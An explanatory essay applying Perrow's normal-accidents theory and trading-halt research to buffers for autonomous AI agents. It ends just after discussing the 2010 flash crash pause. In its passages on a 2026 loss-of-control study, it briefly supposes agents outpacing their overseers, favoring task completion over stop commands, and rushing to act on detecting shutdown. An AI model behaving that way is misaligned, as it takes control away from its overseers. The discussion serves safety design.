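# Loosening tight coupling in systems that use autonomous AI: trading halts, rate limits, reserves and reversal windows

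## Perrow's three options and what a buffer does

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other hazardous systems fail. He argued that some of these systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them, because of their interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. Parts are tightly coupled when a change in one reaches the next at once, with no slack between them, and loosely coupled when there is time or room to absorb the change.

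Perrow saw three options for systems that combine both properties with the power to cause a catastrophe. Society could abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them so that failures spread less easily. Redesign often means adding a buffer, which is anything that puts time, spare capacity or separation between a failure and its consequences. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too far, grid operators keep spare generating capacity, and banks let customers dispute a payment after it has gone through. Buffers can also be added to systems that use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools or accounts with little or no approval of each step.

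### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of one accident. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They fed a loop of water that drew heat from the reactor's own sealed loop and made steam for the turbine. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. All four failures came within thirteen seconds, according to Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a university course summary of Perrow's book.

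Cooling water escaped through the stuck valve for 140 minutes. The pressurizer, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to keep the pressure steady, seemed to be filling with water. The operators had learned to prevent that, so they cut back the emergency cooling. No instrument showed the water level in the core, and the core overheated and partly melted. The accident released little radioactivity and had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

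Perrow wrote in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone. Nobody had foreseen the combination. He called the accident "normal" because it follows from how the system is put together, not because such accidents are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. He estimated that about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 events that American nuclear plants reported each year were accidents by his definition, and that perhaps 5 or 10 percent of those were system accidents, in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them minor.

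A presidential commission named the operators' "inappropriate actions" as the major cause of the Three Mile Island accident. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow pointed out that eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the emergency water in the same way. Their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. When two crews at different plants make the same "error" in the same situation, the situation is the more likely cause. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also attributed the human errors to equipment design, poor information, procedures and training.

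Figures in the same article show how tightly coupled this make of reactor was. Its steam generators, which take heat from the sealed loop, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two rival designs. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, so a 15-minute margin would have covered that failure, but it would have done little about a relief valve that stayed open for more than two hours. Perrow wrote that the interactions in a normal accident are usually "incomprehensible for some critical period of time" (quoted by a reader in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, 2022). If a buffer runs out before that period ends, it only delays the accident.

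### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow charted systems by complexity and coupling, which vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers understand how it fails but may be unable to stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Post offices are simple and loosely coupled. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions and military early warning systems are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow meant his three options for these systems.

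In the encyclopedia entry he asked for redesign that would make systems "more linear in their interactions and more loosely coupled". Linear interactions happen in an expected and visible order, as on an assembly line. He did not assign particular systems to each option in the entry. In his 1984 book he sorted systems into three groups that differ from those options, weighing each system's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he thought both dangerous and replaceable. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerated and improved chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highways.

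The two schemes overlap only in part. Abandonment appears in both, and restriction is close to scaling back, but redesign has no group of its own in the book and applies to systems in the other groups. Jonathan Wallace and Adam Briggle note in their encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* that Perrow thought shipping could adopt much of the technology that had made flying safer, even though he put ships in the restricted group. Redesign was his remedy for systems that people could not reasonably do without. Anyone who borrows it for a new technology therefore first has to settle what would be lost by not using the technology there at all.

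### Why better management was not enough

Perrow doubted that training and discipline could replace redesign, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two kinds of control at once. In a tightly coupled process, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the whole, so they must decide and everyone else must follow the procedure without argument. In a complex system, failures combine in ways that no procedure covers. Only the people closest to the failures have a chance of working out what is happening, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to work both ways. The only clear solution he saw was "massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies".

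At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators managed the emergency cooling under a central rule against letting the pressurizer fill, which was wrong for that accident. Afterwards the manufacturer sent out new instructions that favored keeping the water on. Within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the guidance moved back towards the old version. Neither rule suited every accident, and the operators had no time to find out which accident they were in.

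Loosening the coupling removes one side of the contradiction, the need for instant orders from the top. If a process can wait, the people on the spot can investigate, ask for help and try something cautious. Perrow found that operators in chemical plants sometimes loosened the coupling themselves by overriding the automatic controls, cutting one part of the plant off from the rest and shutting it down by hand. Making the interactions more linear removes the other side, because a central procedure works well when failures are predictable.

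Researchers in a rival school, High Reliability Theory, think good organization can achieve more than Perrow believed, and they emphasize training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that the systems engineer Nancy Leveson is also more confident than Perrow. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and concluded that Perrow's explained them better.

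Perrow himself limited how much his theory explains. He did not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a confirmation of his analysis, though Wallace and Briggle do. He wrote that *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable, the result of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Most disasters in dangerous systems come from ordinary failures of this sort. The case for buffers holds whichever kind of accident is more common, because extra time or distance also limits the damage from a plain mistake.

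### Air traffic control

Perrow's main example of successful loosening is air traffic control. He wrote that the system was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. A separation rule keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart, so a pilot who drifts off course or a controller who gives a wrong instruction has some time to correct the error before two aircraft collide. Narrow routes limit which aircraft can come near each other, which reduces complexity as well as coupling. The drawback is that a given stretch of airspace holds fewer aircraft than it physically could.

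The example is encouraging, but it is Perrow's judgment, and he gave no measurements from before and after the change. He wrote that the change decoupled the system "somewhat", and he still placed the airways on the tightly coupled side of his chart. Civil aviation's accident rate fell, as he acknowledged in the later entry, but aircraft, training and incident reporting also changed, and he did not distinguish their effects from those of the separation rules.

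### When safety devices make things worse

A buffer is itself a safety device, and Perrow distrusted safety devices. Some of them cause accidents directly. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. One came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, operators were testing a new safety system when the reactor went out of control, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was also an addition, installed after an earlier failure of the same valve.

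In such cases the new part adds new connections. Engineers usually protect a system by duplicating its components, but Perrow quoted E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who thought the duplicates were also the main source of common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts. Other devices work as designed, but people use up the benefit. Truck drivers with better brakes, for example, go down mountain roads faster. Perrow found that technical fixes in shipping had mostly raised the pressure to produce, a point quoted in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*.

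A buffer can add new ways for a system to fail, depending on how it separates the parts. Perrow objected to keeping pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off, when no engineering reason required it. Moving the pools removes a connection without adding anything that can malfunction. An automatic cutoff also separates two parts of a system, but it needs a sensor, a threshold and a restart procedure, each of which can fail or interact with something else.

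Perrow's own table of traits lists designed-in buffers as a feature of tightly coupled systems. In loosely coupled systems, people can usually improvise with a spare part, a substitute or another route that nobody planned. Designers of a tightly coupled system have to think of every buffer in advance, so their buffers cover the failures they foresaw. Adding one halt or one backup to such a system therefore improves its defenses, but does not give it a loosely coupled system's general ability to recover from unforeseen failures.

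Another drawback of loose coupling is that, as Perrow observed, it "muffles warnings". After the Davis-Besse accident, an engineer at the company that built both that reactor and the one at Three Mile Island wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo passed between departments for well over a year and did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there. But Perrow thought that if every organization in the industry had passed on every signal immediately, they would all have been overwhelmed.

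### Five kinds of buffer

Buffers fall into five kinds, and each costs something on the days when nothing goes wrong.

A pause stops a process so that people can catch up with it. At many crossroads, the lights show red in every direction for a second or two between greens so that a late car can clear the junction. This makes drivers wait a little longer at every change of the lights, though late cars are rare.

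Rate limits cap how many actions a user or program may take in a given time. A bank's daily maximum on cash withdrawals is one example. A thief with a stolen card and its code can take only a day's allowance at first, so the owner has until the next day to notice. Most customers never reach the maximum, but it inconveniences the few with an unusual but honest need, such as someone buying a used car with cash.

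A reserve is capacity that normal operation does not need. A car's spare wheel, for example, costs money to buy, then takes up space and adds to fuel use on every journey. It also runs out, so a driver who has fitted the spare has no protection against a second puncture until someone repairs the first. In larger systems, reserves can be expensive enough to determine the whole design. Perrow wrote that Canada's CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient.

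Partitions divide a system into parts that can fail separately. The DuPont family's gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware had thick stone walls on three sides and a flimsy wall facing the water, so an explosion in one mill blew out over the river and spared the neighboring mills. Fire doors do the same job in an office corridor, but they are heavy and slow people down, so people wedge them open. When the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* caught fire on the Mississippi, the fire spread through a key fire door that somebody had tied open.

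A reversal window is the period in which people can still undo a completed action. Shops that accept returns for thirty days provide one, which lets customers buy without being certain. This costs the shop money because it cannot count a sale as final for a month and has to resell returned goods, often at a discount. The window protects customers only where the action can be undone, so it would not help someone who regrets a haircut.

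## What models say about when delays, limits and partitions help

Whether a buffer is large enough depends partly on how much harm a faulty process can do before somebody stops it. That harm is at most the process's speed of action multiplied by the time people need to detect the fault, decide what to do and act. Suppose an AI agent manages the settings of a large computer network and begins to make 50 wrong changes a minute. If the operators take 30 minutes to stop it, it makes 1,500 wrong changes. A rate limit of 5 a minute would reduce that to 150. If the operators have split the network into ten equal partitions and the agent can reach only one, the damage stays within a tenth of the network, however many changes the agent makes.

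A rate limit lowers the speed, and a better alarm or a ready off switch shortens the delay. A partition changes neither, but if nobody ever notices the fault, it still protects the other nine-tenths of the network, whereas a rate limit only postpones the damage.

Rate limits can also protect less than the simple product suggests, because many alarms go off only after a certain number of errors. Suppose the alarm needs 100 wrong changes and the operators then take 28 minutes to act. Without a limit, the alarm sounds after 2 minutes and the total is the same 1,500 as before. With a limit of 5 a minute, it sounds after 20 minutes, so the agent runs for 48 minutes and makes 240 wrong changes instead of the 150 that the simple product gives. That is still far fewer than 1,500, but the later alarm is an example of Perrow's observation that loose coupling muffles warnings.

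Limiting the number of actions gives little protection when a single action can do most of the harm. A limit of 5 actions a minute doesn't stop one command that deletes a customer database. The limit also has to cover all the agents together, since ten agents with a limit of 5 each can still take 50 actions a minute.

### Slowing an AI that outruns its overseers

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. One of the eight hazards it lists is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The analysis requires the company's systems to detect this gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If harm has already happened,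 the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did in the meantime and change the design before restarting it.

They also require the time for detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. The natural reading is that overseers must be able to deal with one safety-relevant action before the next one happens. At 50 such actions a minute, they would have 1.2 seconds for each. If detection and intervention took 30 minutes, the agent could take only one such action every half hour. This is much stricter than the speed-times-delay condition, under which a company decides how many wrong actions it could manage to undo and sets the rate limit to match. The stricter rule makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, but it would make an agent too slow for ordinary editing.

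A 30-minute review delay is realistic. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported a delay of that length when it described how it monitors its own coding agents. The delay is counted from the end of the interaction, so if an agent works for two hours, the review comes two and a half hours after it started, enough time for 7,500 changes at 50 a minute. Shutting the agent down may not stop its effects, because automated systems may already have picked up its output, or it may have started other processes that keep running.

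Holding back outputs is gentler than slowing the agent, but it works only for short bursts. If the agent produces 50 changes a minute and reviewers can clear 5, the queue grows by 45 a minute. After an hour, 2,700 changes are waiting, which would take nine hours to review. Reviewers with that backlog are likely to start approving changes without reading them.

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company in their study from public documents and used a language model to draft many of the possible failures. They did not confirm that any of these failures occurs in practice, so their list is useful for deciding what to check but does not show how often an agent acts faster than its overseers can follow.

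### Why a pause might help a market

Economists have built more detailed models of pauses, mostly to study trading halts, also called market circuit breakers. These rules stop trading for a set time when prices move past a set limit.

The best-known argument for halts concerns buyers who stay away because they do not know what price they will get. An investor might be glad to buy a share at 90 when the last reported price is 88, but in a fast market the order could go through at 95, so the investor waits. With fewer buyers, the next wave of sales pushes the price down further. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argued that a large enough surge of orders can move prices far from the level at which supply and demand would normally balance. A pause gives buyers time to learn where prices stand and enter the market. Greenwald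 and Stein claimed only that a properly designed halt "may help". *Critical Market Crashes* gives a more practical argument, that brokers need time to reach their clients for new instructions or for more money to cover their positions.

*Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) formally models the popular idea of a "cooling-off" period and tests the model in a laboratory market where investors fear that cash or buyers will suddenly become scarce. If a halt helps by giving people time to take in news, it should do little when there is no useful news. Similarly, stopping an AI agent for 30 minutes does little if its operators have no record of what it was doing.

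### Why a pause might make things worse

The main argument against halts is that traders anticipate them. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that investors who need to trade will do so earlier if they fear the market may close, which can make prices more volatile because fewer people are ready to take the other side. In what is called the magnet effect, this rush to trade tends to push prices towards a known halt threshold.

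Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model a market with one stock, which pays out at the end of the trading day, and two groups of investors. The first group judges the stock's prospects correctly and starts with 90 percent of the wealth. The second is mistaken, and in the main example too pessimistic. Without a halt rule, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth, so it stays close to the correct one. The first group thinks the stock is cheap at that price and borrows to buy more.

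Under a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls by 5 percent, nobody can sell after the closure, so investors who borrowed to buy stock might be unable to repay if the price fell further. They therefore pay off all their loans by the time the market closes. The pessimists must then be willing to put all their own wealth into the stock, which they will do only at the price they think it is worth. So their valuation sets the price at closure, even though they own only a small part of the wealth.

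Everyone can foresee this, so selling starts before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news now lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because the closure is nearer. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility (the typical size of price movements, here measured per day) is 6 percent at the threshold, compared with about 3 percent without a halt rule, so the same news moves the price about twice as far. The price is also up to 1.2 percent lower than it would be without the rule. If the day began at 100, the market closes at 95 on news that would otherwise have left the price at about 96.

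The effect fades during the day, since a closure at three in the afternoon locks investors in for less time than one at eleven in the morning. It is stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the ordinary price is then further above their valuation and falls further when they set it. Chen and colleagues warn, based on the model, that a regulator who studies price records from before halts existed will underestimate how often a halt would occur, and may choose a threshold that is too tight.

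In the model, the halt achieves one of its aims by making very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, almost by definition, because trading stops. But it also makes medium-sized gaps more likely and raises volatility on a typical day. Whether a regulator judged the halt a success could therefore depend on which measure it used.

Whether a halt helps or hurts investors depends on why they trade. Some trade to share risk, for example by selling stock to someone who can better afford a loss, and a halt blocks these useful trades. Others trade because they are wrong about the stock. They lose money on average, so a halt protects them. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues stressed the harm to risk sharing in their 2017 draft, but concluded in the published version (2024) that halts can lower or raise overall welfare, depending on which motive matters more.

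The model exaggerates some of the harm from a halt. Its halt lasts until the end of the day, while the first two American thresholds stop trading for only 15 minutes, so investors have much less to fear. Chen and colleagues also deliberately left out the information problem that Greenwald and Stein thought a halt could solve. They wanted to show what harm a halt does when nothing is wrong with the market, so the two models do not contradict each other. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the results of such models tend to follow from what they include. Models in which some investors know more than others support the use of halts, and models that follow prices close to the threshold tend to produce a magnet effect. Real trading data are broadly consistent with the rise in volatility, but they are not enough to determine which kind of model fits a real panic.

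### Setting the threshold

The fear of being late can also cause a run, as it does at a bank. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, modeled a market with two periods, in either of which a shock may force many investors to raise cash at once. A dealer buys whatever they sell but pays less for each additional share. Because early sellers get better prices, some investors sell in the first period although they don't yet need the cash, and those sales prove unnecessary if the shock never comes.

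The ideal halt would block only these premature sales, but a regulator may be unable to tell them from sales by people who need cash now. The threshold should therefore be loose if a shock is probably happening already, so that people can sell, and tight if one is fairly likely to come later, to hold back premature sales.

A tight halt threshold backfires when a later shock is possible but unlikely. Suppose that selling too early to avoid the shock could cost an investor 10 percent, which is a lot to risk over an improbable event. A halt at 5 percent cuts that possible loss by about half, so more investors sell, and their selling pushes the price towards the halt.

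Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits China's experience. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when the regulator suspended the rule. The magnet effect in the model by Chen and colleagues would explain the episode equally well, and so might other reasons for the fall. The episode is good evidence that tight thresholds can fail, but it does little to show which model is right.

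Halts can be triggered by measures other than price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also derived a magnet effect from investors' anticipation of a halt, and found that triggering the halt by volatility instead of price reduced the problem. A slow, orderly fall would not trigger such a halt, however deep it went. But traders can watch volatility too, and Lera and colleagues described their proposal as a first step. Another model, in *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023), stops trading when an order makes the market too illiquid, meaning too hard to trade in without moving the price. This rule also made the mathematics easier, and the model is not evidence that exchanges would do better with it.

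Chen gave Vereckey similar advice in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. He recommended wider thresholds for markets that normally move a lot, and said regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. When American trading was halted four times in March 2020, he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the threshold.

These results apply outside finance wherever people know that a stop is coming and lose something by being caught in it. A payment service that freezes withdrawals once they reach a published total gives its customers a reason to withdraw early. An AI agent that changes network settings has no money to lose, but the list by Carlucci and colleagues includes two possibilities that would have a similar effect. The agent's training may favor finishing the task over obeying a stop command, or the agent may detect the shutdown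 and act quickly before it is complete.

### When delay causes the trouble

In the models discussed so far, slowing an agent down never makes its own mistakes worse. It can when the agent's job is to correct something that keeps changing, because the delay makes the agent act on old information.

Suppose a program keeps an online service supplied with servers. The service needs 1,000 and has 900. Every minute the program checks how many it has and adds or removes enough to close the gap. With up-to-date information, it adds 100 servers and is finished.

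Now suppose its information is one minute old. In the first minute it adds 100 and reaches 1,000. In the second it still sees 900, so it adds another 100 and reaches 1,100. In the third it sees 1,000 and does nothing. In each of the next two minutes it sees 1,100 and removes 100, which brings the number down to 900. It waits a minute and then starts adding again, and the number swings between 900 and 1,100 forever. If the information is two minutes old, the swings grow, and the number climbs to 1,200, falls to 600 and then rises to 1,700.

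Smaller corrections solve the problem. If the program closes only a quarter of the gap each time, even with information one minute old, the numbers run 925, 950, 969, 981 and 989 and settle at 1,000 without overshooting. Longer delays require smaller corrections. Speed and delay matter together here too, but now they determine whether the system settles at all.

Limiting the size of each correction makes a program gentler. Holding every correction for half an hour until a person approves it also seems cautious, but it makes the program's information half an hour older, and the approved correction may by then be the wrong one. Holding actions for approval suits a task like paying an invoice, where the right answer will be the same in half an hour, but it is dangerous for a task like balancing supply and demand from minute to minute.

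Stopping a process can also cause damage. Carlucci and colleagues' list of possible failures includes a stop between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation, for example after a program has deleted the old version of a file but before it has written the new one. They also list corrections that make the original damage worse. An off switch therefore needs to stop the process at a safe point as well as quickly.

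### Leveson's objection to Perrow

In all these models, designers can adjust coupling. Nancy Leveson, whose hazard-analysis method Carlucci and colleagues used, thinks Perrow underestimated designers' ability to do this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, called his conclusion "overly pessimistic". They accepted his case against duplicate parts and extra safety devices, but said redundancy was the only engineering remedy he had considered, and was among the least effective and most expensive.

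Decoupling is one of many options engineers have. They can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, install interlocks that prevent an action until conditions are safe, or prevent wiring mistakes with connectors that fit only the right socket. Dulac and colleagues also argued that designers do not have to predict every accident. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways a ship could sink.

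Their example of the Mars Polar Lander shows that coupling is not the only concern. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced false signals. The software took these as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as intended. A delay between the signal and the shutdown would have helped only if the software had used the time to check the signal.

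Perrow charted complexity and coupling as separate dimensions, but Dulac and colleagues think that tight coupling produces interactive complexity. If they are right, loosening a system gives people more time and also leaves them fewer surprises to deal with.

Perrow has a good reply to the charge that he considered only redundancy, because he also called for looser coupling and simpler interactions. His main example was air traffic control, and Dulac and colleagues explain its safety in much the same way. They note that controllers divide the airspace into sectors and the flight into phases, with strict limits on how one controller hands an aircraft to another. Both sides therefore recommend decoupling. Perrow could also answer the lifeboat example by pointing out that lifeboats save people only if the ship sinks slowly enough to launch them.

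The remaining disagreement is whether organizations will give up some functionality and efficiency to loosen coupling. Dulac and colleagues wrote that designers choose tight coupling because it often allows more of both, though simpler designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals". Perrow could accept that and still doubt that owners would choose the simpler design. Some of the evidence in the same paper supports that doubt. NASA flew the space shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers in force on a list of just over 4,000 critical components, each waiver allowing flight despite a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Aircraft carriers have slack in peacetime because they can delay or divert landings, but Dulac and colleagues warned that in war the speed of operations may come before safety.

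## What the inquiries into the 1987 and 2010 crashes found, and the trading halts that followed

Greenwald and Stein developed their argument for halts after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 percent. President Reagan appointed a commission to find out why. An inquiry gives different evidence from a model because investigators can use trading records and interviews with traders to work out who sold what and in which order.

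### October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, blamed much of the 1987 crash on two trading strategies that tied the New York stock market to the futures market in Chicago. A stock index future is a contract whose value follows a basket of shares, so an investor can sell one future instead of hundreds of stocks.

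Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. They followed formulas that required selling futures when the market fell, and selling more the further it fell. Index arbitrageurs profited when futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, by buying futures in Chicago and selling the shares in New York. On an ordinary day this keeps the two prices in line. In October 1987 it carried the portfolio insurers' selling into the stock market, and the lower share prices then triggered more selling under the formulas.

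The formulas also produced a backlog of sales. Share prices fell by about 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday of the week before the crash. The Brady Commission estimated that, after this fall, the formulas required portfolio insurers to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. That left at least $8 billion to sell on Monday, and other traders who understood the formulas tried to sell first.

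On Monday the link between the stock and futures markets partly broke. The New York Stock Exchange's computers could not handle the orders, so arbitrageurs could not sell shares fast enough, and futures prices fell far below share prices. Investors who might have bought shares held back because they took the low futures price as a sign that shares would fall further. Tight coupling had spread the selling, but its accidental failure did not act as a buffer, because nobody had planned what buyers should do when the two prices diverged.

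The commission concluded that shares, futures and options were in effect a single market and should halt together, under rules agreed in advance. If only New York stopped, the selling would move to Chicago. The commission argued that a severe crash would stop trading anyway, through "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned halt would give firms time to check who could still pay, and it would let buyers see how many sell orders were waiting. It would also remind portfolio insurers that they could not always sell as much as their formulas assumed.

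The commission also recommended that one federal agency oversee all these markets. Wall Street traders generally thought its proposals were too radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). Oversight stayed divided between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

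The two regulators had surveyed the major firms' trading together, but the CFTC (1988) doubted that portfolio insurance and arbitrage had reinforced each other in a "cascade". Its staff thought the theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment was a result of the general fall in share values, not its cause. Trading records can show that the insurers sold and that arbitrage passed the selling on, but not how far prices would have fallen without them.

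From October 1988, all American stock, options and futures markets were to halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, then about 12 percent, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, then about 19 percent. A group of federal regulators had expected to review the thresholds every quarter to keep them near 12 and 20 percent. But the thresholds did not change as share prices rose, and by July 1996 they equaled falls of only 4.5 and 7 percent. That month regulators halved the length of the halts and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds, which went up to 350 and 550 points in 1997.

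### The halt of October 27, 1997

Even the new thresholds were too low. On October 27, 1997, worries about a financial crisis in Asia pushed the Dow down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, by 2:36 p.m., triggering the market-wide halt for the first time. The Dow had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998).

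SEC staff interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups. All of the firms thought the first halt had come too early. Trading had been orderly, no firm reported panic selling, and none had a cash problem that a 30-minute halt could solve. Most firms simply waited during the halt, and investors with standing orders on the New York exchange did little or withdrew them. Buyers already knew where prices stood that afternoon, and the staff judged the halt "benign" but of little use.

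Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. At 3:30 it reached the second threshold, which required an hour's halt. Only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed early. The next morning prices fell again, then rose, and the Dow finished 4.71 percent up.

Nearly all the firms said the second threshold had acted as a magnet. The figures partly supported this. The S&P 500 index of large companies fell 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent a minute before the first halt, and 0.10 percent a minute between the two halts. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which usually means that fewer people are willing to trade. But a simple magnet effect would have made prices fall steadily faster as they neared the threshold, and this did not happen. Earlier in the afternoon, the Dow had come within seven points of the first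 threshold and then recovered about 70 points.

With evidence from only one event, the SEC staff declined to blame the second threshold. They were more confident that an early close had been unnecessary, and that the prospect of one may have hurried sellers. For designers, the end of a halt therefore matters as much as its start, as in the model by Chen and colleagues, where traders sell early because they fear being locked in.

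In April 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. This fixed the problem with the 1988 rules, whose thresholds were set in points and so represented smaller percentage falls as the market grew.

### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The new thresholds were so wide that they played no part in the next crash. On May 6, 2010, shares were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. The CFTC and SEC did not name the seller, but it was widely reported to be the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market (CNN Money, 2010).

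The investor used a program that was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. When the same investor had sold a similar amount before, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time they took about 20 minutes, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

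The 9 percent rule was a poor rate limit because it tied the program's sales to trading volume, which can rise without any new buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles to 40,000, the program sells 3,600.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the program sold, then began selling them at about 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading was heavy even as real buyers were disappearing. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

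At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The pause starts when the latest trade would set off a chain large enough to move the E-mini more than six points, roughly half a percent. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The investor's program kept selling the other half of its order until about 2:51, but there were now enough buyers to absorb it, and the price still rose.

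Individual shares kept collapsing. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or unexpected losses. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at stub quotes, which are prices such as one cent that dealers posted only because they were required to offer a price, and never expected anyone to accept.

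Differences between exchanges' rules may have made the 2010 crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges carried on. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reports that some market participants said the slowdown drove sell orders to places with even fewer buyers, while others said it helped by giving buyers time to gather. The Brady Commission had described the same problem of uncoordinated halts on a larger scale.

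About 86 percent of securities never fell 10 percent below their 2:40 price. A few traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3:00. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price. About 70 percent of the securities that had fallen at least 60 percent were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

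The exchanges cancelled some trades, which served as a reversal window, but they set the cutoff only after the trades had taken place. If a share had been at $100 at 2:40, a sale at $40 was cancelled but a sale at $41 stood. A trader who had bought at $40 and quickly resold at $90 could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the share. That risk gives such traders a reason to stay out of the next crash, when buyers are needed. The regulators acknowledged that the procedure had to be more consistent and predictable.

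### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

The timing makes the pause look very effective. The episode also fits Greenwald and Stein's argument, since buyers had left without any important news and came back after a brief stop. The same safeguard had triggered several times in similar conditions during the 2008 financial crisis.

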